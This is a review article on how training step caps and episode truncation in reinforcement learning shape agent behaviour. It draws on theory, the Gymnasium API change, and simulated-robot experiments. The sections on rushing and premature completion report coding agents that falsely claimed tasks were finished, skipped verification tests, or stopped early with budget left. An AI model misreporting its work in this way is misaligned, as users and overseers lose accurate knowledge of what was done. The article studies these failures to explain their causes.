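# Episode truncation and step caps in training: effects on how agents finish, rush and give up

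## How episodes end and why training caps them

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and adjusting the program so that better-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An episode, or run, is one attempt at a task, which lasts until it ends or something cuts it off. Developers now use this method to train language models as agents, which carry out tasks such as repairing software by issuing commands and reading the results over many rounds. Training usually sets a cap, which limits the steps, rounds or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that one episode may use. The limit that an agent meets later, in a test or in a user's hands, is its budget, which can be far larger than the cap. A cap might leave an agent with habits that persist under a larger budget, such as hurrying, declaring work finished when it is not, or stopping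 while there is still something worth trying.

### Rewards, returns and values

Hopper, a standard test in the field, illustrates the basic terms. It is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The state is the situation at one moment, such as the angles and speeds of Hopper's joints. An action is what the learner does next, in this case a set of pushes from the motors. The reward is a number the learner receives after each action; suppose it is one point for every step that Hopper stays up. The policy is the rule that picks actions from states, and training changes that rule.

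The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps after the next one counts for about 0.37 of a point, and a Hopper that never fell would have a return of 100.

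A value estimate is the learner's prediction of the return from a given state, perhaps 90 for a Hopper in mid-stride and 2 for one that is already tipping over. Bootstrapping uses that prediction in place of the rewards not yet seen. If Hopper earns one point and lands in a state valued at 80, the new estimate for the previous state is 1 + 0.99 × 80, or 80.2, where 0.99 is the discount factor. The learner can make this update before the episode ends.

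*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward typically comes once, at the end, such as 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Trainers commonly set γ to 1, so a success is worth the same however long it took. They also rarely bootstrap, and nearly all the methods in the survey learn from the final result instead.

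### Termination and truncation

Termination is when an episode ends because of the task itself, through success, failure or the agent's own decision to submit. For example, if Hopper falls over at step 212, the episode terminates and no more reward can follow. Truncation is when something outside the task cuts off an episode that could have continued, such as when the simulator stops and resets at step 1,000 while Hopper is still hopping.

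The distinction is easy to lose in code. Early versions of Gym, a widely used library of practice environments and the forerunner of Gymnasium, had one signal, `done`, which indicated only that the environment needed a reset. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that version 0.26 replaced it with two signals because a learner that bootstraps should value a terminal state at zero and a truncated state at its estimated value. The agent normally cannot observe the limit, so in Hopper it gets no warning before the episode is cut off.

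*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) separates tasks that are limited by nature, like a race over a fixed time, from tasks in which the limit is only a convenience of training. In a race, the agent should be time-aware, meaning that it observes the remaining time. The simulated robot Hopper then learns to throw itself forward in the last moments, gaining distance and falling. That policy is best for a run of fixed length but useless for a robot that has to keep going. The cap on a coding agent is nearly always a convenience of training, because someone who wants a bug fixed does not care that training stopped at turn 60.

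### The episode of a language-model agent

For an agent, the natural unit is larger than the token. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, defines an episode as the complete execution of a task and a turn as one request to the model with its response. In a coding task, the model might write a few lines of reasoning and then make a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. The harness, the software around the model, runs the command and appends the output to the text. On the next turn, the model rereads the whole text. This text must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

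*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software tasks that each take hours. The text the models wrote made up about 0.5% of all the tokens they processed, and most of the rest was earlier material sent again with every request.

The model largely decides when an episode ends. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent with a tool that prepares a patch (a file of code changes), but the model has to issue a separate command to submit it, and preparing the patch does not score it. A run that exceeds its turn or context limit counts as truncated, while a submission on the last permitted turn counts as complete. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of models that control robots by writing code, agents finish by calling `done` with a report and a claim of success or failure. OpenAI's Astra ended 72 of its 75 attempts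 that way, compared with 63 and 54 for two set-ups that used Anthropic's Opus. When an agent reaches a budget limit first, nobody learns whether it thought it had finished.

### Why trainers cap episodes

Generating the episodes often uses more computing resources than any other part of training. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it can take up to 70% of them when a single answer may run to 16,000 tokens, and that one round of generation takes 15 to 20 minutes with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The bottleneck is memory bandwidth, because the hardware must keep loading the model's weights together with a cache that grows with the text. The problem is worse for agents. *Long-MDR* (2026), which studies agents that research questions using text and images, notes that every extra interaction may call an outside tool and add its output to the context, so the model has more to process at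 every later turn.

Even for a small model of 9 billion parameters, the baseline used by Tang and colleagues takes 16,928 training episodes. The model makes eight attempts at each of 46 tasks before every update, or 368 episodes per update, and there are 46 updates. Each episode is capped at 60 turns and 65,536 tokens of context. In the final test, the model makes one attempt per task, and the caps rise to 150 turns and 131,072 tokens to leave it room to "read, verify, and submit". Tang and colleagues give cost as the reason for the tighter caps in training.

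Caps have uses beyond saving money. Frequent resets put a simulated robot into more varied situations, so Pardo and colleagues recommend keeping time limits in training even for tasks that have none. With a weak policy, the late part of a long episode is also often wasted. *Long-MDR* describes unproductive tails that consume computing power and contribute little to the reward signal, and its training starts with a small limit on tool use and widens it to 75 turns as the policy improves. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) raises the turn limit in stages for similar reasons. Long episodes may also make training unstable. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites an earlier report that training with a large interaction budget "quickly collapses", and argues that beyond some length extra turns bring no systematic gain while the cost keeps rising.

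Some runs would also never end without a cap. The Farama Foundation's first reason for time limits is that an agent may wander in circles forever. Language-model agents can get stuck in loops too. Desai and colleagues logged one trial with 877 identical tool calls in a row.

Episode length also depends on the policy being trained. In Hopper, better policies have longer episodes because a robot that does not fall continues until the time limit, and Pardo and colleagues found that some agents reached the limit more often as they improved. Coding agents have no such fixed relation between skill and length. Yang and colleagues point out that the length of a language model's episode is both an output of the policy and an influence on its training.

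A cap could teach the model something unintended, because the model can avoid truncation by submitting earlier. If a truncated run earns nothing and a run submitted at turn 40 sometimes earns 1, training favours any behaviour that gets a submission in before the cap at turn 60. The model may learn to work more efficiently, but it may also learn to check its work less, since checks use up turns and raise reward only when they catch a fault. How strongly the cap favours early submission depends on whether the trainer scores a truncated run as a failure, grades the unfinished work or leaves the run out of the update.

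### Rushing, premature completion claims and early giving up

Rushing means skipping checks or taking shortcuts to finish sooner than the task requires. Tang and colleagues saw something similar in the second half of training, when their model ran fewer verification tests before submitting a patch, although it had a testing tool and received reminders to use it. They then changed the tool that prepares the patch so that it runs the related tests automatically. They did not vary the 60-turn cap, so it is unknown whether the cap contributed. A model that has become better at repairs might simply need fewer tests.

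A premature completion claim is a statement that a task is done when it is not. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 real coding sessions. In one, a developer asked an agent to verify a piece of work again, item by item. The agent answered that 10 of 10 tasks were in place and that the feature worked end to end, but the developer's next message reported a database error caused by a missing column that the feature needed. Such claims can also be less obvious. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent was asked to turn a text field into a dropdown. It reported "All changes are in place," but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text fields.

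An agent gives up early when it stops without a solution even though it has budget left and further work could help. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run on a research task that ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The model sketched a hypothesis, wrote no experiment code, and ended with "Ready for your next instruction". Given those words, it may have been treating the task as a conversation and expecting a reply, rather than giving up.

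The agent's final report distinguishes the last two habits, which can otherwise look alike. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) ran nine leading models through chains of software tasks, with two to four hours for each step, and labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing feature. In another 26%, it named specific gaps and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

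The 26% are only possible cases of giving up early, since the definition requires that more work could have helped. Zeng and colleagues say their runs cannot settle whether it could have, because failing agents seldom used the time they already had. Some runs are also borderline. In Desai and colleagues' tests, an agent building a compiler submitted its work as final knowing that 2 of the 780 visible tests failed, and it scored zero under all-or-nothing grading.

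### Two questions and five rival causes

Do caps cause these habits, and if so, do the habits last when the agent has a larger budget? A model that hurries under a cap of 60 turns but slows down when it has 150 has adapted to its budget. If it keeps submitting at turn 40 whatever the budget, it shows length overfitting, which means that a model trained under a tight cap fails to use extra turns later.

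The cleanest test of whether a training cap causes a behaviour would be to train two copies of a model identically except for the cap, then give both the same large budget. Without this comparison, the behaviour could also have at least five other causes.

Length penalties are the closest alternative to step caps as an explanation for short runs, since trainers often apply them on purpose. Yang and colleagues describe several methods that reduce the reward for long outputs, some with a penalty that grows as the output gets further past a threshold. A discount factor below 1 has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. At γ = 0.99 per turn, a success at turn 20 is worth 0.83 and one at turn 60 is worth 0.55. Length penalties and discounting both reward brevity even if no run reaches the cap.

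The prompt can also affect when an agent stops. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two agents on research projects, and both finished with less than half of their budget for model calls spent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The paper's explanation is that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. But it also mentions a note on a public leaderboard, PostTrainBench, saying that someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. If simply asking an agent to continue leads to useful work, then the agent was able to do more and the instructions were part of the problem.

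An agent may also be reacting to a limit stated in its prompt. The prompts in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) state the maximum, completed and remaining turns before every action, in both training and testing. The test limits range from 10 turns for database queries to 70 for a small grid game. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents with a budget tracker search broadly when the budget is large and sparingly when it is small. The agents in *SWE-Marathon* did not know their time limit. Pacing under a stated budget is a different skill from pacing under an unknown one, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

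A larger budget nearly always brings a longer context, which can itself degrade performance. Desai and colleagues found that in Anthropic's Claude Code the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as runs of identical consecutive tool calls grew longer. Hard tasks could produce both the repetition and the failures, so this is weak evidence about cause. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how agents degrade over them. A model that gains nothing from extra turns may therefore be held back by the length of its transcript, whatever cap it trained under.

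Agents can also fail because they are unable to do the task. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) set agents to build cheap programs that reproduce what their underlying language model can already do, within 5 million tokens. Many runs exhausted the budget. Removing the limit improved some agents substantially, but most runs still fell short of the language model itself, and other agents had delivered poor solutions without running out of tokens. Zeng and colleagues compared successful and failed sessions by the same model on the same step and found that they lasted about equally long (median ratio 1.05), so an early stop on a failed task does not by itself show that the agent rushed.

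## What theory says about time limits

A time limit can change what an agent learns to maximise, even when the developer added it only to save money. Pardo and colleagues worked out when this happens, using problems small enough to solve by hand. They studied reinforcement learning in general, and could answer exactly some questions that are hard to settle on a coding agent, such as whether hurrying near the end of an episode is a mistake.

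### Two objectives and two targets

Suppose that an episode can last at most T steps. In a race over a fixed time, the limit belongs to the task. No rewards exist after step T, so the return from step t stops there:

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

The value of a state then depends on how much time is left. A Hopper in mid-stride with 500 steps left can still collect far more reward than one in the same stride with two steps left. Pardo and colleagues therefore write the value as v(s, T − t), where s is the state and T − t is the number of steps remaining. The remaining time is part of the state, just as the joint angles are, because what happens next depends on it.

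When the limit is only a convenience of training, the rewards after the cutoff still matter, although nobody observes them. The value of a state is the expected sum of the rewards up to the cutoff and the discounted value of S_T, the state the agent has reached at that point:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(S_T) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

A learner that bootstraps can use either definition to compute a target, and it moves its estimate towards that target after each step. In the table, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and V is the learner's current estimate.

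| What happened on this step | Target if the limit belongs to the task | Target if the limit is a training convenience |
|---|---|---|
| The episode goes on | r + γV(s′, T − t − 1) | r + γV(s′) |
| The task itself ended | r | r |
| Time ran out | r | r + γV(s′) |

Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to use r alone as the target at the cutoff of a task that has no natural limit. The error can be calculated for a simplified Hopper that earns one point a step, never falls, and looks the same at every step, so the learner keeps a single value estimate, V. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. If the learner uses r alone at a cutoff of T steps, one target in every T is 1 and the others are 1 + 0.99V, so the estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − 1/T)). That is about 91 for a cap of 1,000 steps, 75 for 300 steps and 38 for 60.

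The 60-step learner gets the same estimate as an uncapped learner with a discount factor of about 0.97. A one-point reward fifty steps away then counts for 0.26 instead of 0.61. So a tight cap with the wrong target makes an agent prefer a small quick gain to a larger one that takes longer.

The opposite error is to keep the estimated value of the next state when the limit is part of the task. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give the example of a race over a set number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, it does not matter that the car would crash just after the line. If it counts as truncation, the agent drives as though the race will continue, which is safer but slower.

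Pardo and colleagues call the right-hand column's treatment of the cutoff partial-episode bootstrapping. They recommend it for any cutoff that the task did not cause, not only time limits. The environment can reset freely because the learner does not treat the first state of the next episode as a continuation of the last one. The method needs a reasonably good estimate V(s′), so the agent must have explored what lies beyond the cutoff. If episodes are short and always start from the same place, the agent may never get that far, so Pardo and colleagues advise varying the starting states.

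The correction is now routine in some branches of the field. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), which studies simulated walking robots, uses it under the name infinite bootstrapping. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

### States that look the same

An agent that cannot observe the remaining time faces state aliasing, where situations that differ in important ways look identical to it. For the same state, the learning target is r when time has run out and r + γV(s′) when it has not, and the learner averages the two. To the agent, the cutoff looks like a random event that can happen in any state.

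The apparent chance that an episode will end in a given state depends on the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that stays in its starting state for the whole episode would see the episode end there once in every T steps, where T is the time limit, while an agent that always leaves at once would never see it end there. As the policy changes, records of where episodes ended go out of date, which is a particular problem for algorithms that learn from a store of past experience.

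The smallest example in the paper is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave state B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode lasts T steps, so the best plan is to stay for T − 1 steps and jump on the last, for a total reward of 1.

An agent that cannot see the time can only jump with some fixed probability p at each step. With T = 2 and no discounting, jumping at once earns 1 and then loses 1, for a total of 0. Waiting one step and then jumping earns 1, and this happens with probability p(1 − p). The best choice is therefore p = 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average, while an agent that can see the time earns 1. With T = 3, jumping on the first step totals −1, on the second 0 and on the third 1. The average is −p + p(1 − p)², which is negative for any p above zero, so the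 best policy is never to jump. The conference version of the paper says that never jumping is also best for T = 2, an error that Pardo and colleagues corrected in a revised version.

The Two-Goal Gridworld illustrates the averaging. An agent moves around a grid with a goal in the top-right corner that gives a reward of 50 and another in the bottom-left that gives 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. An episode starts in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. The agent learns by Q-learning, a bootstrapping method, using a table with one value for each action in each cell.

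A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49, and a cell next to the smaller one is worth 19. For a cell two moves from the larger goal, Pardo and colleagues take the agent to have one, two or three steps left with equal probability. In two cases out of three the learner bootstraps from the neighbouring cell, and in the third it sees only the cost of the move:

$$v = \tfrac{2}{3}(-1 + 0.99 \times 49) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) \approx 31.3$$

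The estimate is wrong however much time is left. With two or three steps left, the agent can reach the goal, so the cell's value is 47.5. With one step left, the agent can't reach the goal and the best it can do is stay put, so the value is 0.

The error gets worse further out, because each cell's inflated value feeds into its neighbours' estimates. Applying the same formula again gives 19.7 for a cell three moves from the larger goal and 12.0 for one four moves away. Episodes last only three steps, so the true value of the cell four moves away is 0 if the smaller goal is also out of reach. Pardo and colleagues call this a leakage of value to out-of-reach states. Their agent without a clock always heads for the closest goal, incurring the penalty for moving even when it cannot get there in time.

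Either of two changes to the learner fixes this, but they produce different behaviour. The first makes the agent time-aware, with a separate table of values for each number of steps remaining. This agent goes to the closest goal when it has enough steps and otherwise stays where it is, which is the best policy if the three-step limit is real. The second leaves the agent without a clock but uses partial-episode bootstrapping, which treats the three-step limit as only a feature of training. This agent learns to go to the larger goal from anywhere. For example, from a cell next to the smaller goal and six moves from the larger, walking to the larger goal is worth about 41.7, compared with 19 for taking the smaller one.

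The agent learns a six-move plan although no training episode lasts more than three steps. From each episode, it only has to learn how the value of one cell relates to the value of the next, and its estimates join these pieces together. Short episodes therefore do not have to produce short-sighted agents, provided that the learner bootstraps and some episodes start near the goal.

### Taking more risk near a deadline

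In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars problem, a vehicle is stuck behind slow traffic nine places from its exit. At each step, the agent can stay in the queue, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, the agent should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, it should wait first, because waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking first succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88.

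Distance also matters. A car nine places away with nine steps left must advance every time, which has a probability of about 13% if it always overtakes and 0.2% if it always waits. In Pardo and colleagues' experiment, the time-aware agent adjusted its risk to both the distance and the time left. Agents without a clock settled on various worse mixtures of overtaking and waiting, depending on the random starting conditions.

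Taking more risks near a deadline is therefore not in itself a sign of bad training. A coding agent with one turn left does better to submit an unchecked patch than to run a test whose result it cannot use. Hopper's dive at the end of a fixed-length run is the same kind of behaviour. This becomes a fault when the deadline is not real, or when the agent keeps doing it in situations with more time.

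### Learning from complete returns

Some methods do not bootstrap. REINFORCE, one of the oldest, runs an episode to its end, adds up the rewards received, and makes the actions taken more or less likely depending on the total. Pardo and colleagues note that such methods do not suffer from the leakage of value. In the gridworld, an agent that starts four moves from any goal receives only the penalty for each move. Its return is −1, −1.99 or −2.97, depending on how many steps it has left, whereas Q-learning assigns that cell a value of 12.0.

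Complete returns are enough to solve the gridworld even without a clock. The best policy there is to walk if a goal is within three moves of the start and otherwise to stay, and an agent that follows it is never two moves from a goal with one step left. An agent without a clock cannot solve the Last Moment problem, however accurate its returns are, because the right action in the same state changes with time and the agent cannot tell the last step from the first.

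Complete returns also have a drawback in capped training. The sum of rewards stops at the cutoff, so the learner maximises the return up to T whether or not the limit belongs to the task. The method does not estimate the value of the last state, so there is no estimate to add back. Yang and colleagues' survey found that most language model training works this way, so partial-episode bootstrapping is usually not available to correct for a cap. The trainer has to make that correction through the score given to an unfinished run.

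Agents that aren't told the time often still do reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, the agent may seldom see the same state at different times, the discount factor may be small enough to hide the effect of not knowing the time, or the observations may reveal the time, for example through the distance travelled.

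The last reason probably applies to language-model agents. A model rereads its whole transcript on every turn, and Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit never varies, elapsed time is as informative as remaining time. A model trained under a fixed cap of 60 turns could therefore learn to use the length of its transcript as a cue to wrap up at around turn 55, even with no countdown in its prompt. If the budget later rose to 150 turns, the model would still wrap up at around turn 55, with about 95 turns left. The theory doesn't show that models do learn this, but it does show that leaving the limit unstated doesn't prevent it, and that varying the cap between episodes would make the cue less reliable.

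### Older and newer work on finite horizons

The idea that the best action depends on the remaining time is much older than Pardo and colleagues' paper, which credits Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, with first demonstrating its importance in reinforcement learning. Adding the time to the state lets an ordinary learning algorithm solve a problem with a deadline, but Harada showed that this is inefficient because the algorithm ignores what is already known about how time works. For example, if the world behaves the same way at every step, an algorithm can learn from one observed move about that move at every remaining time. Pardo and colleagues accept the inefficiency because they also want to cover tasks in which the rewards or the effects of actions change with time.

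*Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) presents a related approach that learns a separate value for each number of future steps. The value for ten steps ahead bootstraps from the value for nine or fewer, so no estimate bootstraps from itself.

Other work asks how long a cap must be before it stops mattering. With a discount factor below 1, distant rewards count for so little that cutting them off changes the return only slightly. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to correct for truncation without bootstrapping. It lets episodes run on past their nominal limit until the missing part of the return is within a chosen tolerance. If no reward exceeds r_max and the episode runs k extra steps, the missing part is at most

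$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the error falls below 1 point out of a possible 100 after 459 extra steps. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses a similar bound to replace an endless task with a finite one and gets nearly the same length for the same tolerance.

Both bounds break down at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, because a success at turn 200 is then undiscounted and a cap at turn 100 removes its full value.

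### Episodes of uncertain length

A cap does not have to be a fixed number. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, studied agents whose episodes have a random length that the agent does not know in advance, such as a visitor's stay on a website. They proved that maximising total reward in such episodes is equivalent to maximising a discounted reward over an endless one. The weight on step h is the probability that the episode is still running at that point:

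$$\gamma(h) = P(H \ge h)$$

If every step has a 1% chance of being the last, maximizing expected total reward is equivalent to ordinary discounting with γ = 0.99. For other distributions of episode length, the weights on future rewards follow a different curve, and the best action may depend on the step number as well as the state.

Applied to a training cap, the result shows that randomising the cap would remove the sudden cutoff but still reward finishing early. Under a fixed cap of 60 turns, a success at turn 60 counts in full and one at turn 61 counts for nothing. If the trainer instead drew each episode's cap evenly from 31 to 90 turns, a success at turn 30 would count in full, one at turn 60 would count for about half on average, and one at turn 90 would count for a sixtieth. If each episode had a constant chance of ending at every turn, the agent would have no reason to behave differently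 late in an episode, although it would still prefer to finish sooner.

Mandal and colleagues assume that the length of an episode does not depend on what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. Its example is a passenger who takes over from a self-driving car because the ride is uncomfortable, so the agent's driving affects when the episode ends. The paper's algorithm estimates the probability of an interruption and uses it to adjust the discount factor as the episode proceeds. A token cap resembles this case more closely than a turn cap does, because an agent that prints long files reaches the limit in fewer turns. A token cap could teach an agent to read less as well as to finish sooner.

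Cutting episodes short can also be a deliberate choice. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers how to get the best possible estimate of a policy's return from a fixed total number of steps. Discounting makes early steps matter more, so it is better to collect episodes of different lengths, with additional short ones, than to make them all equally long. The follow-up, *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024), shows that the best schedule depends on where the rewards fall. If the only reward comes on the first step, every later step is wasted. In other problems, any truncation makes the estimate worse. One example is a coding task that gives a reward only when the finished patch passes its tests, because cutting a run short removes the only reward it could have produced.

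*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) estimates how good robot policies are from recorded episodes, some of which timed out before the robot had succeeded or failed. Treating a timeout as a failure underestimates policies, especially those that make a mistake and then recover, such as a robot that grips an object badly and adjusts its hold. The paper's method reduces this bias by bootstrapping from later states that also appear in successful episodes. If the same holds for language-model agents, a cap that scores unfinished runs as failures would most penalize agents that go back and correct their own work.

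### How the software came to separate the two endings

The theory had little effect on everyday practice while the most widely used software made the distinction easy to miss. In older versions of Gym, the information that an episode had hit its time limit was available, but only as an optional entry called `TimeLimit.truncated` in a dictionary of extra details, separate from `done`. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the incorrect line of code that resulted, next to the corrected one:

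```
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - done) * vf_next_state    # incorrect
vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - terminated) * vf_next_state
```

The first line sets the value of the next state to zero when an episode stops for any reason, while the second does so only when the task itself has ended.

According to the Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes*, most implementations of deep reinforcement learning were incorrect because they treated `done` as termination. In July 2022, the Foundation checked the top four Google results for a tutorial on DQN, a popular learning algorithm, and found that only one, from TensorFlow Agents, handled termination and truncation correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed its own interface, which returns the discount factor for each step instead of `done`.

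The maintainers considered copying Google's design or putting the extra information inside `done`. They rejected both because old code would have kept running without errors, so nobody would have been prompted to fix it. They also thought that a discount factor belongs to the learning algorithm rather than the environment. Version 0.25 introduced separate `terminated` and `truncated` signals as an option, and version 0.26 made them the default, deliberately breaking old programs.

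Someone still has to decide whether an ending counts as termination or truncation. The Farama Foundation counts a time limit that is part of the task as termination. A robot that leaves the permitted area counts as truncated if the boundary is only a physical restriction of the set-up. Even the maintainers had to correct how their car-racing environment classified finishing the last lap, in version 0.25.

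Software that collects experience in fixed-size blocks can also bootstrap from the wrong state. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast training calculations, distinguishes the end of a block from both termination and truncation, because the episode continues in the next block. After a truncation, the next entry in the block belongs to a new episode. A learner that bootstraps from that entry would use the value of the new episode's first state instead of the value of the state where the old episode stopped, so the software has to store the old state's value separately.

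## Experiments in simulated control: short training episodes, long tests

Simulated robots and video games take little enough computing that a researcher can train the same agent many times, change only how the time limit is treated, and then run the finished policy far past that limit. Pardo and colleagues did this in 2018 with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that bootstraps and keeps each change to the policy small. Most of their tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained every PPO agent with the same 10 random seeds, which set the agent's starting point and the chance events of training, so a consistent gap between two versions is unlikely to be luck.

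### Giving the agent a clock

On 19 standard MuJoCo tasks, Pardo and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that received the remaining time as an extra input. The limit was 1,000 steps per episode in every task except one robot arm task, where it was 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary PPO often kept pace at first and then levelled off, as it did on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. As these agents improved, they hit the limit more often, which made state aliasing a bigger problem.

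With a discount factor of 1, ordinary PPO often broke down completely. This may not apply to language models, since their trainers rarely bootstrap.

In 300-step Hopper episodes, the version of PPO with a clock reliably learned to dive at the last moment. Ordinary PPO did not learn the dive. With a discount factor of 1, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

Pardo and colleagues did not report running the diving robot past step 300. Their experiment shows that a known deadline can produce a last-moment dive, but not that the dive persists under a longer time limit. A robot that observes the remaining time might postpone the dive if the clock showed 1,000 steps.

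### Training short and testing long

Pardo and colleagues tested persistence by changing the goal for Hopper and the walker to moving forward indefinitely. Training episodes stopped at 300 steps, while test episodes could run for a million, about two hours of simulated time. They trained one version of PPO that treated the cutoff as a real ending and another that used partial-episode bootstrapping, as well as ordinary PPO with the usual 1,000-step limit. The bootstrapping version scored significantly higher on both robots.

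The paper's introduction describes a still shorter case, in which a Hopper trained with bootstrapping on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, 5,000 times the length of its training episodes. This is consistent with the results on short episodes in the small gridworld.

The scores on the long test are weaker evidence of persistence than the million-step hop, because they are sums of discounted rewards. If the discount factor was the 0.99 used in training, rewards after step 300 carry about 5% of the weight, and a robot that fell at step 400 would lose less than 2% of its score. Pardo and colleagues do not say how many of the 10 Hoppers lasted the full million steps.

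Their Infinite Cube Pusher task avoids this problem by counting successes. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target. When the cube arrives, the agent earns 1 point and the target moves elsewhere, so the task never ends. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than ordinary PPO.

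In both tasks, a longer run mostly repeats a skill that fits inside a training episode, such as one hop or one push. A long software task is less repetitive, because later work depends on earlier decisions and may need skills that never came up before the cap.

*MoCapAct* (2022) trained a simulated humanoid to copy recorded human movements, using clips of at most six seconds. When tested on whole recordings, the humanoid tended to do worse on longer ones, although it could follow some of them reliably. The paper attributes this to the training data, which contains no states from, say, 30 seconds into a run, so longer recordings lead to unfamiliar situations. Some decline would occur anyway, because a longer recording offers more chances to fall.

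*Learning to Locomote* varied the starting pose instead of the episode length. A simulated walker trained from a nearly fixed pose scored about 2,460 from that pose. It scored 199 when the test drew each starting joint angle from half its permitted range, while walkers trained on those varied poses scored about 1,790. This supports the advice to vary the starting states when episodes are short.

A short test can also hide a fault. Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, studied a benchmark whose walking test lasts two seconds. Their controller plans each movement by simulating a short stretch of the future, and does not learn. Using the benchmark's own reward, it scored well for two seconds, but when the test continued, its median reward over six runs fell almost to zero. After they added terms for balance and posture, the controller kept the maximum reward.

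Meser and colleagues blame the short episodes for the loss of balance. However, their planner looked only 0.35 seconds ahead on the walking task, so the two-second limit probably hid the poor balance rather than causing it. Their box-pushing task is a closer example of rushing. The simulation stopped as soon as the box reached its target, and the robot lunged at the box and ended up in postures it could not recover from.

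### Where the treatment of the limit matters most

Mishandling the time limit does more damage when an algorithm learns from a replay buffer, a store of past moves that it samples repeatedly. An earlier study had found that large buffers slow learning in a small gridworld with a fixed start and goal. Pardo and colleagues repeated it with 30 seeds, a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of 1 per step. Their ordinary learner also got much worse as the buffer grew. When it bootstrapped at the cutoff, it learned faster and the size of the buffer made almost no difference. Much of the slowdown attributed to large buffers therefore came from mishandling the time limit.

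*Learning to Locomote* tested the same correction on simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm that uses a replay buffer. Episodes had a limit of 1,000 steps, and the paper averaged 10 runs for each version. The gains were largest for Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, because they reach the limit more easily. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end when it falls, so they always run to the limit. A clumsy Hopper usually falls long before step 1,000, so the correction seldom applies to it.

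These policies are tiny compared with language models. The TD3 policy has two hidden layers of 256 units, or roughly 70,000 parameters, while the small coding model that Tang and colleagues trained has 9 billion. The TD3 policy also receives a reward at every step, so it learns a lot even from an episode that stops at the limit, whereas a coding run that stops before submission may earn no reward.

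In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once and later ran the policy on the real machine. Episodes timed out after 20 seconds, or 1,000 control steps, and the robot could not observe the time. The robots could learn to walk without bootstrapping at the time-outs, but with it, total reward was about 10% to 20% higher on both flat and rough ground, and the value estimates were much more accurate.

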